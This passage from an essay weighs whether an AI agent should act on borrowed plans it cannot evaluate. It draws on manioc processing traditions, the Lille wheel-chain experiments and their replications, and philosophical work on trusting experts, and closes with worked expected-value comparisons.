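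Some steps cannot be made reversible. Veloso and Carbonell's planner ruled out sending the rocket early by trying it during planning, when it could still backtrack. A real rocket would have been stuck at B. Before taking a step like that, the agent has to do a dry run on a copy, and the copy must be accurate in whatever respect makes the step dangerous. When a step can be undone, the agent can rely less on the copy and more on noticing trouble quickly.

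## The case for following strategies one cannot explain

Noticing trouble quickly doesn't help when the harm takes years to appear, but people have avoided some such harms for thousands of years by following procedures they couldn't explain. Their success is the best argument against the strict rule of never acting on a strategy one cannot evaluate.

### Steps that seem pointless

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that grows in poor soil and survives drought, but its bitter varieties release cyanide when people eat them. Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, uses it as his main example in a chapter of *The Secret of Our Success*, which the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* quotes at length.

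The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape bitter manioc roots, grate them and wash them to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day. Societies in the Americas that have relied on bitter manioc for thousands of years show no sign of chronic cyanide poisoning.

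Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who wants to save time. She decides that all this work is meant to remove the bitter taste, and finds by leaving out steps that a much shorter method also removes it. Nobody gets sick at first. Years later her family develops the symptoms of chronic poisoning, which can include goitre and paralysed legs. Even then she would struggle to connect them with a food everyone had eaten for years without apparent harm.

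None of the four abilities that make up evaluation protects her. She doesn't know what the procedure depends on, she correctly predicts that the food will taste fine, and she sees no failure for years. When she compares the two methods, the dangerous one looks better. Someone who copied every step without thinking would be safer than someone who could evaluate the procedure a little.

Copying only part of a procedure can be fatal too. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* recounts how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers later made their own without having learned the full preparation, which makes a harmful enzyme in the plant less toxic. The cakes filled their stomachs, but both men grew weaker and died.

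Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans act on faith. Anyone can notice that the hard work removes the bitterness and prevents immediate sickness. Only the two-day wait seems to need another explanation, so they asked Darna Dufour, whose field research Henrich relied on, whether waiting affects the taste. Dufour replied that waiting gives the bread a more sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer, and called the last steps "costly in time, but not effort". Mercier and Morin accept that the Tukanoans may have come to like the taste because they had always waited.

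This weakens the case for blind faith, but the strict rule still has a problem. A cook who waits for the taste has a reason, though not the one that protects her family. If somebody offered her a quicker way to make the bread sour, she would have no reason to refuse it, even if it left the cyanide in.

### Better wheels without better understanding

A tradition's history rarely shows how much its inventors understood. So Maxime Derex and three colleagues studied the question in a laboratory experiment with students in Lille, France, and published it in 2019.

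The students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that they could move along it. The wheel speeds up more easily when the weights are near the hub, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass begins high. The best setting is a compromise between the two.

Participants worked in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five tries, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two settings and the resulting speeds. Each person then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

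On their final try, the first people in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for the track. The fifth and last people averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds, close to the best possible speed of about 154. The average score on the ten questions was 4.60 for the first people and 4.47 for the last, so understanding had not improved.

In another 14 chains, participants could also write a theory for the next person, and the wheels improved at about the same rate. Only 6 of the 56 people who inherited a theory received one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

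Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, a team in Lyon, suspected that the experiment's questions had hidden some of the learning. Their own account, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, explains that the questions had a third answer, "no difference", which was always wrong. People who expected each answer to be right equally often might have chosen it a third of the time. For *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), the team repeated part of the experiment with longer tests that left out that option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. They found that understanding rose as the wheels got faster.

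A third run, with 90 people in Gothenburg, complicates both results. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) also removed the "no difference" answer, but still found no link between people's test scores and the speed of their wheels. Speed was linked to the quality of the theories people wrote. They argue that the original test was flawed because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pairs of them, which is a different skill.

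The wheels improved in all three experiments, so the disagreement is about what people understood. Even the Lyon result doesn't prove that understanding made the wheels faster, because later participants began with better wheels and may have learned from them. Högberg and colleagues note that in Lyon, people who used the wheel without inheriting anything also understood it better than people who never used it. This is a further argument against the strict rule, because an agent may have to follow a strategy for a while before it can understand it, and the rule would forbid that.

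But unlike many borrowers, the students got an exact speed after every try and lost only a little time and money on a bad wheel. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024), a review of such experiments, concludes that technology can improve without accurate causal understanding as long as people selectively copy what succeeds. People can do that only if they can tell what succeeded.

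In *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022) found that people benefited from borrowing mainly by copying successful designs. Participants designed virtual arrowheads, with scores of up to 1,000. In one round, those who could see designs better than their own averaged 822, against 626 for people working alone. Those who saw only worse designs averaged 638, although simulations showed that others' failures could have taught them something useful.

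### When conditions change

In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (2022), O'Madagain and Tomasello accept that people can copy a technique successfully without knowing the reasons for it, but only while the situation stays the same. They imagine an apprentice who learns to wrap sinew around an arrow just below its stone tip. The wrapping seems to hold the tip on, but its main purpose is to stop the shaft from splitting. If the apprentice moves somewhere without sinew, she may use a copper ring instead. The ring holds the tip, but the shaft splits on the first impact. If she had known the reason for the sinew, she would have looked for another way to reinforce the shaft, such as a cloth wrap.

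Knowing the reasons for a choice also helps people who get lost. In an example from Plato, a traveller knows which road leads to the city of Larissa. If he also knows that he chose it because Larissa lies to the north, he can still find his way after losing the road. An imitator that drifts off its expert's path is like a traveller who knows only the road, because it has no reasons to guide it back.

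The manioc example shows how a tradition can fail when conditions change. Konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently paralyses the legs, occurs in parts of Africa where people eat badly processed bitter manioc and little protein. *Konzo* (Nzwalo and Cliff, 2011) reports more than 1,000 cases in Mozambique during a severe drought in 1981. Hungry people take shortcuts, which supports Henrich's advice to keep every step. But drought can also raise the toxins in the roots to levels that the traditional methods can't make safe. A family that followed every step could still be in danger, and only someone who knew what the steps were for would have reason to do more.

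Explanations can also mislead, as the one-factor theories did in Lille. Language models easily write plausible explanations and often accept false ones. An explanation helps an agent adapt a plan only if the explanation is true, and checking it may be as hard as checking the plan.

Henrich even describes a practice that may have worked better because people misunderstood it. Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated a caribou's shoulder blade and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. The cracks were probably random, which may have kept the hunters from returning to places that caribou had learned to avoid. Henrich suggests that if the hunters had found out that bones can't predict anything, they would have gone back to following their instincts. That seems likely if they had learned only that much, but a hunter who also understood why choosing at random helped would have kept the bones or used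 dice.

### What made traditions reliable

Long selection, stable conditions and visible results made it reasonable to follow a tradition like manioc processing. Plans that agents borrow often lack at least one of these.

| | Manioc processing | A newly written plan | A stronger model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long selection | Thousands of years of use | None | None for this advice, though the model may have a long record |
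| Stable conditions | Usually, except in drought | Until the software or the task changes | Only if the model knows about recent changes |
| Visible results | Over many years and many families | If someone tests the plan | If someone checks the outcome |

Selection depends on visible results. In Henrich's account, nobody had to connect manioc with paralysis, because people copied families that were healthier and more successful. This copying can work even when the harm takes decades to appear, but only if families do things differently and people can see which ones prosper.

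People have little reason to adopt a better method when they can't see the harm it prevents. *Konzo* describes a simple "wetting method" that removes much of the remaining cyanide from cassava flour. According to *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages*, only 30% to 40% of households adopted it in two villages in Mozambique, where rainfall was normal and there were few or no new cases. In a part of the Democratic Republic of Congo where konzo occurs every year, 68% to 94% of households adopted it.

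A plan that someone wrote last week has not been through any of this. The skill files that clearly helped agents were ones people had picked for quality. Public files compete for downloads, but a file may win them with an attractive description even if its instructions don't work. The University of Notre Dame page similarly objects to Henrich that selection favors whatever helps a practice survive, which may not be what is true, moral or efficient.

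A stronger model's advice is harder to classify. The advice is new, but the model may have solved thousands of similar problems. Unlike a wiki page, the model can also take the details of the present case into account, if the agent knows them and passes them on.

### Trusting someone who knows more

People also follow living experts, whose advice may be too new for any tradition to have tested. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that if a layperson has good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, then the layperson has good reason to believe the claim, even without being able to understand the expert's reasons. A layperson who insisted on working everything out alone would often end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

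Experts depend on one another in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If people followed the strict rule, they would have to give up manioc bread and much of modern science.

Hardwig's argument is about claims, but a plan also has to suit the case it is applied to. A surgeon examines the patient before operating, whereas whoever wrote a skill file has never seen the system on which an agent will use it. Even if the writer has excellent reasons to believe that the procedure works on a certain kind of system, the agent still has to check whether its own system is of that kind.

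Hardwig's rule also leaves open how a novice can recognise an expert. Goldman tries to answer this with five kinds of evidence, including track records and agreement among experts. Some of the five are more useful to an AI agent than others.

Track records are the most promising basis for trusting a strategy one cannot explain. Goldman points out that a layperson who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether one happens on the predicted day. Similarly, an agent that can't judge a plan for speeding up a database can often measure whether the database got faster. If it records the results, it can learn which sources give good advice on which kinds of task. The kind of task matters because a model's reputation for mathematics is weak evidence about its advice on restarting servers. In experiments that Derex and colleagues review, people likewise preferred someone who had earned prestige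 in the same field, and they followed a prestigious person only when prestige was a reliable sign of success.

Agreement is useful only if the sources are at least partly independent. Suppose two advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree they are right 64 times out of 68, or about 94%. If one repeats the other, their agreement adds nothing, and they are still right only 80% of the time. For two language models that learned from much the same text, or from each other, the figure falls somewhere in between.

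An agent can check some credentials, such as whether a file comes from the team that maintains the software. It can also ask who would profit from the advice, although a hostile source will try to hide this.

How well an expert argues is probably the least useful sign. Goldman suggests that a novice who can't follow a debate might still notice which expert answers objections quickly and smoothly, but language models do that whether they are right or wrong. O'Madagain and Tomasello trust reasons more. In their example, a novice asks several people why they tie up their canoes as they do, and copies the one who explains that her knot resists the tide but comes undone with a tug. Testing the knots would mean waiting for a storm and perhaps losing a canoe, but the novice can judge the explanation because he already knows about tides and ropes. An agent should therefore give weight to reasons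 only where it already knows enough to check them.

### What borrowing is worth

An example shows how much failing to notice mistakes can matter. Suppose an agent's own plan succeeds 60% of the time and a borrowed plan, which it can't evaluate, succeeds 85% of the time. Success is worth 10 with either plan. If its own plan fails, the agent notices early and loses 5, so its own plan is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 on average.

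If the borrowed plan fails, the agent doesn't notice until the damage is done, and it loses a larger amount, L. The borrowed plan is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × L, or 8.5 − 0.15L, which is more than 4 only if L is less than 30. A plan that succeeds far more often is therefore the worse choice if it loses more than six times as much when it fails.

| Loss if the borrowed plan fails | Its success rate | Its average value | Better plan |
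|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 7.75 | Borrowed |
| 20 | 85% | 5.5 | Borrowed |
| 100 | 85% | −6.5 | Own |
| 100 | 99% | 8.9 | Borrowed |
| 1,000 | 99% | −0.1 | Own |

In the first row, the agent notices the borrowed plan's failures as early as its own, so it should use whichever plan succeeds more often, as the permissive rule allows when errors are visible and reversible. If the loss is 5 when the agent catches a failure early and 100 when it misses one, borrowing is worthwhile as long as the agent catches at least 74% of failures.

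The strict rule is right in the third row, where failures are hidden and cause large losses and the source is good but not excellent. In the fourth row, where the loss is also 100, acting on earned trust is better. The borrowed plan is worth using there only if it succeeds more than 94.5% of the time. To be 95% confident of that from the source's record alone, the agent would need to see about 54 successes in a row on similar tasks, or about 500 if a failure meant a loss of 1,000.

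Those successes count only if conditions have stayed the same. In the second row, where borrowing looks safe, suppose the plan's success rate falls to 40% if the system has changed since the rate was measured. An 11% chance of such a change is enough to cancel the advantage of borrowing.

The comparison also depends on how good the agent's own plan is. If that plan succeeds only 30% of the time, it is worth −0.5, so doing nothing is better. Following the borrowed plan then beats doing nothing as long as the loss from an unnoticed failure is less than about 57. Patients are in this position with surgeons because they have no workable plan of their own.

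In all these cases, the agent notices when its own plan fails. The mother in Henrich's story doesn't, because her shortcut does its damage as slowly as a bad borrowed recipe would. If an unnoticed failure causes a loss of L under either plan, the agent's own plan is worth 6 − 0.4L and the borrowed one 8.5 − 0.15L. The borrowed plan is then always better, and its lead grows with L. With a loss of 100, the values are −34 and −6.5, so an agent that can stop and ask should follow neither plan. The Tukanoans didn't have that option because they had to eat.
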